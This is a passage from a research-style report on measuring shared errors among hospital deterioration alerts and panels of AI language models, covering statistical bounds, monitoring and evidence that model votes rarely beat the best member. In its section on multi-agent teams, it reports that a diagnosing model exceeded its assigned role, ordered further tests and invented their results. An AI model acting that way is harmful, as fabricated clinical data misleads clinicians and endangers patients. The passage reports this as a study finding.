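The floor worked best on the uncorrected answers, largely because the models tended to say yes to everything and so often accepted two contradictory claims. The floor is less informative about models that have learned to answer consistently, because it is zero for two models that never contradict themselves, even if they share many errors.

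With the correction, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted on the three harder sets were false, but the lower bound was only 2% to 11%. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that no better lower bound is possible without labels or further assumptions. Whenever both models agree on a pair of claims and are consistent, swapping which claim is true turns a correct agreement into a shared error without changing the models' answers.

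The floor also doesn't show where the remaining shared errors are. To try to find them, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both models accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to its cutoff. About 23% of the least certain 10% were shared errors, compared with 10% of all claims that both models accepted. This ranking could help staff choose cases to review, but errors that both models make confidently are the least likely to rank near the top.

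A hospital could check language models for contradictory claims by asking them separately whether a patient will need intensive care and whether she will remain stable without it. A conventional alert gives only a single risk score for her, so it can't contradict itself in this way. The lower bound on error inferred from contradictions would therefore be zero for the hospital's three alerts, even though they miss the same ten patients every month.

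## Recovering outcome evidence from treated and untreated patients

The alerts' votes cannot reveal the ten patients a month whom all three miss, so the hospital has to use patient outcomes. Treatment has altered many of these outcomes, though more in some groups than in others. Staff treat the 112 patients a month who trigger at least two alerts. The 666 who trigger none include all ten missed patients. Most of this group gets only standard care because staff have no alarm to act on.

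This makes the number of joint misses easier to recover than the all-fail rate, which divides that number by everyone who would have deteriorated without treatment. The rate also depends on how many of the 112 flagged patients would have deteriorated, and treatment prevents us from observing that outcome for most of them.

### Monitoring only the untreated

The simplest method is to exclude everyone who got extra treatment and track an alert's performance on the rest. The alert's overall accuracy on those patients is a poor guide, because most of them are at low risk. But Feng and colleagues show that the method can work if the hospital instead tracks how often patients with a given score deteriorate, provided that one of two conditions holds.

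The first condition is that there is no unmeasured confounding once the score is known. Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to who would have deteriorated without treatment, so the untreated have the same underlying risk as the treated. The analyst can also adjust for other recorded factors, such as age. The condition fails if a nurse gets a patient treated because the patient looks grey, but nobody records that.

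The alternative condition allows the nurse to influence who gets treated, provided that her influence stays constant over time. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment, but only 20% of the untreated ones do, because nurses pick out the sickest to treat. If the true risk rises to 40% and the rate among the untreated rises to 30%, the ten-point gap cancels out and the hospital correctly measures a rise of ten points, though it still doesn't learn that the risk is 40%. If the nurses get better at picking out the sickest just as the alert gets worse, the rise will look smaller than it is. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a coincidence, their test's power to detect the problem dropped by 30%.

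The test is a version of the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to notice when a process goes wrong:

1. Use an initial group of untreated patients to estimate how often those with each score deteriorate.
2. For each new untreated patient, calculate how far her outcome departs from that estimate.
3. Add up the departures from every possible starting date to the present, and keep the largest total.
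4. Simulate many series of outcomes in which nothing has changed, to find out how large the total gets by chance.
5. Raise an alarm if the real total exceeds that limit.

Because the test tries every starting date, the hospital doesn't need to know when the problem began.

Feng and colleagues tried it on the records of 2,434 surgical patients, with a model that predicted nausea or vomiting after an operation. They counted a patient as having had extra treatment if she received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm, and the alarm came in late 2020. The chart had begun to climb in May. The anesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs, and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, so there were several plausible causes. A version of the model that retrained after every ten patients set off no alarm. (Its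 retraining and its monitoring used separate patients, since sharing them can break the conditions above.)

This example is a limited test because Feng and colleagues assumed that the first condition held and used old records, in which no doctor had acted on the model's scores. Their simulations are more informative about an alert in use. In one, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the alert got worse mainly for the patients at highest risk. Detecting the decline took much longer in this case, because few of those patients were left untreated.

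The hospital could run the same test on patients who trigger no alert. If a software update doubled the joint misses from 10 a month to 20, the rate of deterioration in that group would rise from 1.5% to about 3%, and the test would eventually detect the increase. But the test detects only changes, so it would never reveal the 10 joint misses that have occurred every month since the alerts went live, because they are part of the baseline.

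### Weighting by the probability of treatment

Another approach weights each untreated patient to represent similar patients who were treated, as well as herself. If staff treat 90% of patients of a certain kind, each untreated one counts as ten people, herself and nine treated patients. In general, her weight is 1/(1 − e), where e is the probability of treatment for a patient like her.

The table applies this to the 112 flagged patients, 87 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. It assumes that staff leave a random share of the flagged patients untreated.

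| Share treated | Patients left untreated | Weight of each | Estimated number who would deteriorate, with typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 | 2 | 87 ± 9 |
| 90% | 11 | 10 | 87 ± 28 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 87 ± 93 |

If staff treated 99% of patients, the estimate would be zero in about four out of ten months and at least 100 in the others. If they treated everyone, there would be no untreated patients to weight.

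The estimate is biased as well as subject to chance, because staff don't choose whom to treat at random. If they treat 95% of the flagged patients who would deteriorate and 73% of those who would not, they still treat 90% overall. But only about four untreated patients then deteriorate, so the weighted estimate is 43 instead of 87.

Feng and colleagues avoid weighting partly because it becomes unreliable when staff treat nearly all patients of a certain kind. Weighting also requires the hospital to know each patient's probability of treatment, which is hard to estimate because clinicians' trust in an alert changes over time. The method is more usable for joint misses because staff treat few of the patients whom no alert flags, so the weights stay close to 1. A nurse's unrecorded suspicion can still bias the result.

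### Bounds when some outcomes are missing

Suppose nurses, acting on their own suspicion, get 30 of the 666 unflagged patients treated, including five of the ten joint misses. Five of the other 636 deteriorate. If the hospital counts the 30 outcomes as unknown, it can conclude only that there were between 5 and 35 joint misses.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a general way to narrow such a range. They write the risk in a group as

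risk = observed risk + share unobserved × gap

where the gap is how much higher the risk is among people with missing outcomes. Nobody can observe the gap, so the analyst has to choose limits for it and accept the range of answers that follows. One of the quantities this covers is the share of people who would have the event although an algorithm scored them as low risk. A joint miss is the same thing with three silent alerts in place of one low score.

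| Assumed risk of the 30 treated patients | Joint misses a month |
|---|---|
| Anything | 5 to 35 |
| 1 to 25 times that of the untreated | 5.2 to 10.9 |
| 1 to 10 times that of the untreated | 5.2 to 7.4 |
| The same as that of the untreated | 5.2 |

The two most precise answers are wrong. Without treatment, five of the 30 treated patients would have deteriorated, about 21 times the rate among the untreated. The difference is this large because the nurses are good at choosing which patients to treat. A hospital with good nurses should allow for a large gap between the two rates.

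It can also calculate how large the gap would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unobserved confounding suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how much confounding would make the difference disappear. In the hospital's case, there are fewer than eight joint misses a month unless the treated patients had at least 13 times the risk of the untreated. Doctors can debate how likely that is, which they couldn't do if they had only the estimate of 5.2.

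We can also bound the all-fail rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that staff treat all 112 flagged patients and nobody else. The hospital sees 13 deteriorations among the unflagged, 10 of them in patients who triggered no alert. If it knows nothing about how the 112 treated patients would have fared without treatment, the total who would have deteriorated is between 13 and 125, and the all-fail rate is between 8% and 77%, a nearly useless range.

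But about 44 of the treated patients deteriorated in spite of treatment. If treatment never causes a deterioration, they would also have deteriorated without it, which brings the total who would have deteriorated untreated to at least 57. The all-fail rate is then at most 18%, and the true rate is 10%. Even the bottom of this range is ten times the 0.8% expected if the alerts were independent. Badly distorted records can therefore still contain good evidence of shared errors, provided that few of the unflagged patients got treatment.

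### Clinicians who treat different patients

One doctor might treat a patient whom another would leave untreated. If patients are assigned to doctors at random, the patients of the doctor who treats least can represent all the doctors' patients.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses this idea to compare algorithms with judges who decide on bail. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, but the most lenient judge jails few people, so nearly all of that judge's outcomes are known. The paper's method, contraction, starts with the defendants whom the lenient judge released. The algorithm "jails" the riskiest of them until its jailing rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares failures to return among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released.

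In economics, the assignment of decision-makers is called an instrument. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, list three conditions it must meet. The decision-makers must differ in how they decide. Which one a person gets must be unrelated to that person's risk, after adjusting for recorded characteristics. And the decision-maker must affect what ends up in the record only through the decision. Even then, an exact answer requires a further assumption that they consider overly strong, so they also derive bounds.

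The worry is justified. Suppose two hospital teams each receive, at random, 1,000 patients who triggered no alert, and 15 patients in each group would deteriorate without treatment.

| | Team that treats few | Team that treats many |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 20 | 80 |
| Treated patients who would have deteriorated | 3 | 8 |
| Untreated patients who deteriorate | 12 | 7 |
| Possible number who would deteriorate | 12 to 32 | 7 to 87 |

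Because random assignment made the groups alike, the answer must lie in both ranges, so it is between 12 and 32. All the useful information comes from the team that treats few patients.

The exact formula instead divides the difference in observed deteriorations by the difference in the number treated. That gives 5/60, or 8.3%, when the true risk is 1.5%, because it measures the risk of the extra patients whom the second team treats, and they are much sicker than average. The formula would be right only if the reasons the teams disagree about a patient were unrelated to how ill she is, and with competent teams they are strongly related.

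Hospitals rarely assign patients to doctors at random. Rambachan and colleagues mention the shift or weekday on which a patient arrives as another source of variation. This is convenient but easy to get wrong, since people who come in on a Sunday night may be sicker than those who come in on a Monday morning. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour notes that newer methods for the same problem were demonstrated in criminal justice, where courts are a more natural setting for this kind of comparison than hospital wards.

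### Whether disagreeing alerts are a natural experiment

An alert sounds because of something in the patient's chart. When three alerts disagree, patients who set off only the first therefore differ from those who set off only the second, and they may well differ in risk. This makes it misleading to compare the alerts to three judges of different strictness, since courts may assign judges by chance.

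Disagreement between systems becomes useful when chance decides which alert the staff follow. Two neighbouring hospitals might use different products, with ambulances taking similar patients to whichever has a free bed. An analyst can also compare patients on either side of a threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did with the score of 65 at Stanford. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) develops a general method for using such variation. It advises recording the algorithm's inputs and every recommendation, including those that people overrule. Keeping these records takes little effort, and nobody can do the analysis later without them.

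The alert must also affect the patient only through the treatment under study. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) formally assumes that, given the decision, the outcome is the same whatever the recommendation was. This assumption could easily fail on a ward. A nurse who sees an alert may check on the patient more often, which may help even if nobody orders a drug.

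None of this can reveal patients whom all three alerts miss. When no alert fires, staff get the same advice whichever one they follow, so there is nothing to compare. When the alerts disagree, comparing outcomes can show which to trust for those patients. For the ten patients whom all three miss, the variation in treatment has to come from clinicians' own decisions.

### Withholding alerts at random

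The hospital could create the variation itself by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients. The software would still calculate all the scores, and those patients would get standard care, so their records would provide the untreated outcomes missing for everyone else.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a group for a related purpose, retraining a risk score safely. In its example, doctors give aspirin to women with high risk scores for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, which alters the outcomes that a new score would learn from. The paper suggests picking some women at random, giving them the best care available without calculating a score, and fitting the new score to their data. Women who had a score but received no aspirin are not a substitute, because they usually received none due to their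 low scores.

The group has to be large enough to produce a good new score, but everyone in it goes without the existing one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm from this approach grows in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N, so eight times as many patients means about four times the harm. They also argue that withholding the score can be the more ethical choice, since it confines the harm to a few people, while the alternatives leave everyone with a less accurate score.

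That argument is weaker when the purpose is to measure shared errors. Suppose the hospital hides its alerts for a random tenth of its patients. Ten of these patients would deteriorate each month, and the alerts would have prevented about four of these deteriorations. Measuring an all-fail rate of 10% to within a fifth takes about 860 deteriorating patients, as calculated earlier, which means more than seven years of withholding alerts and about 370 preventable deteriorations. No ethics committee should approve that for a more precise percentage. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses informed consent, justice and equipoise (the requirement of real uncertainty about which option is better for the patient). Equipoise is hard to claim for an alert that has already lowered mortality in a trial,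 but much easier to claim for a third alert that a hospital is considering adding to its existing two.

*Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that gives everyone two tests and randomises only the patients whose results differ. Two of the hospital's alerts disagree about some 180 of its 1,000 patients a month, so only those patients would need to be randomised. For the other 820, it makes no difference which alert the staff follow. In another design, both tests run on everybody and doctors see the result of only one, chosen at random. This suits alerts, because both can run on the same chart without affecting the patient or each other. But for some patients, the hospital's computers will hold a warning that the doctor can't see.

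Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, calculated for one example that a trial following up only patients whose test results disagreed would need just over a quarter as many recruits as a conventional design. A hospital that copied this design exactly would learn which alert to prefer but nothing about joint misses, because it would not follow up the patients whom both alerts pass over. It should keep collecting those patients' outcomes, which requires no extra randomisation.

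Withholding an AI system from some patients is easiest to justify when its purpose is to spare patients a test or treatment. *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* is the protocol of a trial that began in February 2024, with the last follow-up expected in February 2027. A model estimates the probability that a blood culture will find bacteria, and in one arm the researchers cancel the analysis if that probability is below 5%. In the other arm, the laboratory analyses every culture as usual, so patients lose nothing, and the results include cultures that would have been cancelled in the first arm. If researchers ran two more models on the same patients' records, they could count the positive cultures that would have been cancelled under all three. The ethical risk is limited to the first arm, where a cancelled culture might have revealed an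 infection that needed treatment.

### Introducing alerts in stages

Hospitals seldom turn on new alert software in every ward on the same day. If they randomize the order in which wards start, the wards still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have begun. Analysts have to compare wards on the same date, because the effects of winter or a new treatment protocol could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the alert.

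Hospitals can also use the waiting period to run the alerts on wards that have not yet started, without showing anyone the scores. If the example hospital needs three months to train its staff, it can record all three alerts' votes on about 300 patients who go on to deteriorate under standard care. With an all-fail rate of 10%, it would find around 30 joint misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14%. This is the best evidence about shared errors that the hospital can get with so little effort, and it can't collect it once the alerts are live.

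Delaying the alerts is ethical only if there is a reason other than the measurement, such as training or real doubt about whether they help. Keeping a helpful alert switched off to collect a few more cases is still withholding it.

Some trials randomize whole hospitals instead of individual patients. *Evaluation of the impact of the GRACE risk score* is the protocol of a British trial that randomly assigned hospitals to use a heart-attack risk score or continue with standard care. Each hospital kept its assignment throughout, so the trial compared the two groups in parallel rather than introducing the score in stages. It excluded hospitals that already used the score routinely. Any such study of a popular product faces this problem, because once every hospital in a region uses the product, no comparison group remains there.

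Results from the silent period also go out of date when a vendor updates an alert or the patients change, so they can't replace later monitoring. Hospitals should not assume that vendors will do that monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

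### Reviewing charts that no alert flagged

Once the alerts are live, reviewers can read the charts of patients who triggered none of them. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI judges that grade clinical notes. Teams often send a case to a clinician when the judges disagree, but this can't find an error that all the judges make. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore also recommend that people who don't know the verdicts review a random sample of the cases every judge passed. Reviewers who know the verdicts may be swayed by them. In a mammogram study the paper cites, wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

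Random review gives an unbiased estimate of joint misses, but getting a precise one takes a long time. About 1.5% of the hospital's unflagged patients would deteriorate (10 of 666), so 300 charts would include four or five such patients. If the reviewers found four, they would estimate nine joint misses a month, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 23. More specific alerts would make the problem worse. With no false alarms, 910 patients would be unflagged and 1.1% of them would deteriorate, so 300 charts would include about three who did. If the reviewers found three, the 95% interval for the deterioration rate would run from 0.2% to 2.9%.

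The hospital can do better by sampling some groups of patients more heavily than others. It should review every patient who collapsed without an alert, since these cases are already in the records. The misses that the records don't show are mostly among the 30 or so unflagged patients a month whom somebody treated on suspicion, which is few enough to review by chart. Random sampling is then needed only for the remaining patients, among whom joint misses should be rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analysing targeted samples separately from random ones, because a rate from a group chosen for its high risk doesn't apply to anyone else.

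A reviewer still has to judge whether each treated patient would have deteriorated without treatment, and that judgment can be wrong in the same direction as the alerts. For example, a creatinine result that was late for the alerts is also late in the reviewer's copy of the chart.

A reviewer who reads the chart of a patient still on the ward and sees that she is in danger is ethically obliged to tell someone, and the treatment that follows then alters her outcome. Reviewing charts after discharge avoids this problem but comes too late to help her. The hospital should review charts while patients are still on the ward whenever it can, and record the reviewer's judgment before anyone acts on it.

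### Early substitutes for late outcomes

If the real outcome takes 90 days, the hospital can look for an earlier sign that predicts it, such as a transfer to intensive care within a day. In the earlier example, the alerts had missed 40 patients by the time reviewers learned of the tenth case. If a sign available within a day predicted the outcome perfectly, reviewers would learn of the tenth case after the alerts had missed only about ten patients.

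Substitutes can also fill in for outcomes that treatment has hidden. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds by assuming that the substitute matches the true outcome as often among people with missing outcomes as among similar people whose outcomes are on record. Suppose six of the 30 unflagged patients whom nurses got treated had a worrying blood test beforehand, and the test matches the true outcome 90% of the time. Then between three and nine of the 30 would have deteriorated without treatment. Adding the five known cases gives 8 to 14 joint misses a month, a much narrower range than the 5 to 35 possible without the test.

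The blood test has to come before the treatment, because treatment can change what is being measured. For example, fluids raise blood pressure, so a normal reading an hour after starting a drip is as confounded as the outcome it is supposed to replace.

The assumption of equal matching is harder to check, and it has failed before. Rambachan and colleagues list medical spending among the substitutes that researchers have used for health. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied underestimated how sick Black patients were because it used spending this way. A substitute can also miss the same patients that the alerts miss. If the hospital uses a high lactate result as its early sign, patients whom nobody suspected of sepsis will usually have no result, and the hospital will count them as healthy.

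A hospital can measure early signs without withholding care from any patient. It causes harm if it treats those signs as the outcome, for instance by dropping an alert that seems to make no difference to transfers on the first day but prevents deaths in the third month. An early sign is enough reason to start an investigation, but the hospital should wait for the 90-day results before deciding to remove a safeguard.

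## Whether panels of AI systems have beaten one good system

A hospital could avoid much of the work of measuring shared errors if its best alert alone did as well as all three together. Researchers have compared many machine-only panels with their own members, and in most tests a vote beat the average member but not the best one. Nearly all the tests used language models that answered questions, so they are only indirect evidence about deterioration alerts.

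### When a vote beats the best member

Suppose the best of the hospital's three alerts catches 90% of the patients who would deteriorate, and the other two catch 80% each. A majority vote differs from the best alert only when both of the others disagree with it. If the alerts' errors are independent, the other two correct the best alert for 6.4% of these patients (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly overrule it for 3.6% (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2). The vote therefore catches 92.8%.

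More generally, if three independent alerts catch shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of these patients, and p₁ is the highest, the vote beats the best alert only if

[p₂/(1 − p₂)] × [p₃/(1 − p₃)] > p₁/(1 − p₁)

Suppose the best of three alerts catches 90% of patients and the alerts err independently. If the other two are as good as each other, each must catch more than 75% for a majority vote to beat the best alert. If they catch 70% each, the vote catches 86.8%, which is well above the three alerts' average of 76.7% but below 90%. Shared errors make the best alert harder to beat. If both weaker alerts miss every patient the best one misses, the vote misses those patients too and can at most equal the best alert.

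Beating the average member is therefore an easy test. Comparing the panel with its best member is a harder test, but it can be unfair to the panel because researchers usually identify the best member from the same answers they use to score the panel, while a hospital has to choose its alert in advance.

### Votes by nine judges and by twelve exam-takers

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI and SNLI), and chose the more plausible of two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) and the better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench). Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset.

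| Dataset | Best judge | Vote of all nine | Predicted vote if errors were independent | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time. The vote was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge and 0.2 points more accurate than the best. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the vote's accuracy only to 72.2%, and Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7%. Removing a judge improved the vote in six of nine cases. The judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

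Some of this similarity may come from how the correct answers were defined. For MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Several judges could therefore be marked wrong on the same item because they had good reasons to side with a large minority. But RewardBench has fixed answers, and the effective number of judges was lowest there, so disputed labels are probably not the main cause.

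Kohli also reports that human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That figure comes from a simulation that drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100, as if the annotators were interchangeable, so the simulated annotators could not have individual habits that persisted from one item to the next. The right answers also came from that pool. The comparison suggests that people's errors overlap less than the models' do, but it does not measure how often real annotators err together.

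Kohli's results also give a reason to use panels, because a vote can protect against picking the wrong model, even if it rarely beats the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI but scored only 68.3% on MNLI, so someone who had chosen it for its SNLI result would have done 3.7 points worse on MNLI than the panel.

Newer models produced much the same result on medical exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 3,076 multiple-choice questions to twelve models from six providers, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average model answered about 81.6% correctly, the best 88.3%, and a vote of all twelve 88.0%. The gap between the vote and the best model was small enough to be due to chance, but running all twelve cost about ten times as much as running the best one.

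Nananukul and Kejriwal then tried every possible committee. The best had four models and scored 89.4%, but they chose it using the same questions it was scored on, so a buyer choosing in advance should expect a lower score. A vote of the six smaller models scored 85.1%, above their average of 77.2% but below the best of them, at 86.8%. The result for smaller models matters to hospitals that must keep patient data on their own computers and so can run only small models.

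All twelve models missed 3.5% of the questions, so no rule for choosing among their answers could have scored above 96.5%. On another 8.5%, at least one model had the right answer but the vote was wrong. Someone able to recognise the right answer could therefore have corrected most of the vote's errors.

### The same wrong answer in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadSaFE-200, a test of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled the wrong options that could seriously harm a patient if someone acted on them. The researchers ran 34 models with downloadable weights in March and April 2026 and chose four panels of three models before the analysis.

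Without reference material, the panels scored between 80.0% and 86.5%, compared with an average of 73.5% for all 34 models. The 34 include some very small models, which makes the panels look better by comparison. On average across four panels and three test conditions, the panels' votes were slightly less accurate than each panel's best member and produced slightly more high-risk errors.

All three members chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions, averaged over the panels. When the models could also read passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, the figure was 6.5%. The panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 shows why this matters:

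| Out of 200 questions | No reference material | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| The vote was wrong | 29 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong answer | 14 | 18 |
| The vote was wrong but the models disagreed | 15 | 8 |

Retrieval made this panel slightly more accurate, but it nearly halved the number of errors that disagreement could have exposed. The counts are small. Unanimous errors also rose in two of the other three panels and fell in the third, whose members all came from the Qwen family.

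Better evidence improved the answers far more than voting did. When clinicians wrote a short explanation for each question, the average model's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is an upper limit on what a hospital could expect from better reference material.

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, examined shared evidence more directly. They also tested 34 models, but this time included commercial ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 169 radiology questions twice, once unaided and once with a report that an AI system had compiled from a radiology reference. Every model got the same report for a given question.

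| | Unaided | With the same report |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 74% | 81% |
| Best single model | 148 right (88%) | 154 right (91%) |
| Most popular answer | 153 right (91%) | 149 right (88%) |
| Median share of models giving the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |

The unaided panel beat its best member by five questions, which is one of the clearer successes for a large panel. With the shared report, the average model improved but the panel got slightly worse and finished five questions behind the best model. The report helped weak models most, but it also led them towards the same answers, including some wrong ones. On 11 questions, agreement rose and the most popular answer was wrong. In the worst cases, the share of models with the right answer fell by 79 percentage points.

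A change of four questions in 169 could easily be chance. The counts also need some caution, because the same table reports that when the most popular answer to a board-style question was wrong, it had a median of 15% of the votes. The most popular of five options must get at least 20% if every model answers. The two radiology studies share 169 questions and several authors, so they are not independent evidence.

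The best model changed with the conditions here too. DeepSeek-R1 was best unaided, with 148 right answers, but got only 142 with the report, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 138 to 154. A hospital that had chosen DeepSeek-R1 from the unaided results and then added the reports would have got seven fewer questions right than the vote.

A hospital that gives every member of a panel the same search tool or patient summary may therefore make the members more accurate but their errors more alike. It should test the whole panel with the shared material in place, because testing the models without it would not reveal these effects.

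### Seven systems and 32 real cases

Exam questions describe the findings in words, which removes much of the difficulty of real cases. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, used 32 cases from clinical practice, nearly all with an X-ray or other image that the systems had to read. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and nineteen physicians checked the grades. The seven systems included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Microsoft Copilot, all used through their public chat interfaces.

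The best systems passed 8 cases and the average system passed 6.7. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases. Sharma and colleagues did not report a vote, but their totals imply that a majority of the systems passed at most five cases. Of the 47 passes, seven were on one case and nine were on cases that only one system passed. The other 31 were spread over 11 cases, each with at least two passes, so at most four of those cases can have had four or more. Requiring a majority to be right would therefore have done no better than the weakest systems, which passed five.

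Systems this weak would often fail together by chance, so the eleven joint failures are weaker evidence of shared error than they seem. If failures were independent, all seven systems would still fail about six of the 32 cases. Pairs of systems reached the same pass-or-fail verdict 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected by chance, a kappa of only about 0.23. These figures alone do not justify the paper's conclusion that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion."

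The wrong answers themselves are better evidence for that conclusion. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. In one case, six of the seven systems recommended surgery for a patient who needed conservative care. All seven also missed a hidden second fracture on one hip X-ray. No system expressed uncertainty on any case it got wrong. However, Sharma and colleagues had based some of the wrong options on answers that systems gave in an open-ended version of the test, which made it more likely that several systems would choose them.

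The researchers also chose each case because it had a feature that experts expected to mislead AI systems. The pass rates therefore apply to difficult cases, mostly in orthopaedics, rather than to a hospital's usual patients.

### Panels that divide the work

Some panels give each member a different part of the task instead of having them vote. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the best available model for each part makes the best team. The study used the records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation or diverticulitis. One model chose the tests, another interpreted the laboratory results, and a third made the diagnosis.

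The researchers set aside 20 cases for developing prompts, then used half of the rest to find the best model for each job. The best models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers then compared this team with other arrangements on the remaining 1,190 cases.

| System | Correct diagnosis | Cases with invented test results |
|---|---|---|
| Team of the best model for each job | 67.7% | 13.9% |
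| Best single model doing all three jobs | 75.6% | not reported |
| Best team overall | 77.4% | 0.4% |

The team of specialists did worse than the average single model, which had scored about 73% on the first half of the cases. The best team used two of the same three models in different roles, with Gemini choosing and interpreting the tests and GPT-4o making the diagnosis. This team beat the best single model by 1.8 points, but that is weak evidence for teams because it was the best of 26 teams and the single model was the best of only eight.

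Poor handoffs seem to explain much of the failure. In 7.1% of cases, GPT-4o stopped ordering tests before it had essential information, such as a scan for suspected pancreatitis. Gemini, which was supposed only to diagnose, then tried to order more tests and made up the results. An early omission in a relay leaves every later member with too little information, whereas two members of a voting panel can overrule a third.

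How the researchers picked the "best" models also contributed. They chose GPT-4o to order tests because it covered many of the recommended kinds of test with few orders. Across all the systems, this measure had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). The result is good evidence against assembling a team from separate product scores, but it does not show that a team of specialists must do badly.

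More elaborate teams of AI agents have also performed poorly on predictions closer to those of a deterioration alert. *When Teamwork Fails*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested established team designs on predicting deaths in intensive care from several kinds of patient data. It identifies three structural failures and finds that, as the designs became more complex, small changes to the input affected the predictions disproportionately. The models had no training examples for the task, so teams trained on hospital records might be less sensitive to such changes. In *AgentRx*, Al Jorf and Shamout also found that single agents outperformed simple teams on clinical predictions from real records.

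Discussion between agents can introduce new errors. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found mismatches between the agents' assigned roles and the clinical task at a rate of 22.7%, and unresolved conflicts at a rate of 9.3%. Agents often carried incompatible claims forward instead of resolving them. A final answer that all the agents accept may therefore hide a disagreement that a doctor would want to see.

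### Where panels have helped

Voting has produced clear gains when the members were about equally good. *PersianMedQA* (2025) compared several panels on Persian medical questions:

| Panel | Average member | Vote | Gain over average member | Gain over best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three best models | 80.8% | 83.4% | +2.6 points | +0.3 |
| Five best models | 79.0% | 83.1% | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| Three GPT models | 70.4% | 80.3% | +9.9 | −2.8 |
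| Three Google models | 72.8% | 79.5% | +6.7 | −2.9 |
| Three Claude models | 68.4% | 77.7% | +9.3 | −0.1 |
| Five best open-weight models | 67.9% | 73.7% | +5.8 | +3.3 |

The panel of three GPT models had the largest gain over its average member but one of the largest losses against its best. The best model was almost 13 points more accurate than the panel's average, so the weaker two often outvoted it when it was right. That gap was only 2.5 points in the open-weight panel, which had the largest gain over its best member. The three best models overall had a similar gap but gained almost nothing, so similar accuracy is not enough to produce a large gain. Their errors may have overlapped more, as other studies have found for accurate models.

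The open-weight panel would suit a hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company. But it scored 73.7%, well behind the best commercial model's score of about 83%, so a panel can beat all its members and still be worse than a single product the hospital could buy.

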